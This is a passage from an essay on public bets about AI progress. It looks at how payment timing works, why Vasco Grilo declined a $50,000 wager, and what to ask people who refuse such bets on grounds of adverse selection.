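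The timing of payment is harder to solve. One reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer asked what there was to win if AGI arrived, since neither side would care about the bet after that. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay at the start, as one of Vasco Grilo's critics suggested. This helps the person who expects AGI, but it makes Bouchard's worry about losing the money to a cheat much worse.

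Grilo received another proposal of this kind in 2025. He would pay $50,000 up front and get back $75,000 if AI still couldn't replace a typical senior software engineer by 2031. The proposer had allowed for interest of 4.5% a year, so the bet was worth taking only if Grilo was at least about 83% sure that AI would fall short.

Grilo declined and gave three reasons:

- $50,000 was a large part of his savings.
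- He agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031, and doubted only that this would make the economy grow explosively.
- He expected shares to return about 10% a year, so he wanted a higher rate of interest.

At 10% a year, $50,000 would grow to about $84,000 in five and a half years, so by his own estimate he would have done better to buy shares even if he won the bet. The offer was firm in most respects, although the exact terms still needed work. But Grilo had no reason to update his beliefs, because he hadn't made the claim the bet would test.

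These people cited the terms, the judge, the law, the payment or the size of the stake when they refused, and none said they were refusing because the other side might know more. This suggests that adverse selection justifies refusing a bet much better than it explains why people in AI refuse them. The evidence is only a handful of public exchanges, though, and people who do take an offer as a warning may revise their view without saying so. Anyone who attributes adverse selection as a reason to a person who hasn't given it, such as Musk, is guessing.

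### Questions for someone who refuses

It is usually better to ask than to guess, and the first thing to ask the researcher is whether her stated credence has moved. If she refused 50 cents because her colleague may know more, she should say that it is now 50% or lower. An observer can check this later from what she tells other people. If she still says 80% in her lectures a month later, and has learned nothing since that would explain it, she is using the defence without accepting the lower credence it implies.

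The colleague can also ask her what price she would accept. Someone who has lowered her estimate to 40% might buy at 25 cents, after allowing for what his acceptance would reveal. If she says she wouldn't accept any price, she may still be reasoning correctly, since Ann and Ben couldn't find one either. But she should be willing to bet at some price with someone who has no inside knowledge. If she won't, her suspicion of her colleague isn't the reason she refuses.

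Finally, if she objects to the wording or the judge, as Yudkowsky did to the definition of a break, he can ask whether she would let a neutral party write the terms. If she says yes, they can negotiate the bet, but if she says no, she probably has some other reason for refusing.
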